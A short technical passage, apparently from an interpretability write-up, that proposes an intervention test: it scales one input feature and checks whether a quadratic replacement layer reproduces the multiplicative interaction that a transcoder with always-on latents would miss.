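The comparison should also include an intervention, since low error on ordinary text doesn't show that a replacement has captured a product of features. One could choose two input features that interact strongly in the weights, hold the first at half, normal and double strength, and raise the second by the same amount each time. If the layer multiplies them, the resulting change in its output should be proportional to the strength of the first feature. A transcoder whose latents stay on throughout would change its output by the same amount in all three cases, while the quadratic replacement could match the layer's changes as long as the gates involved stay open.
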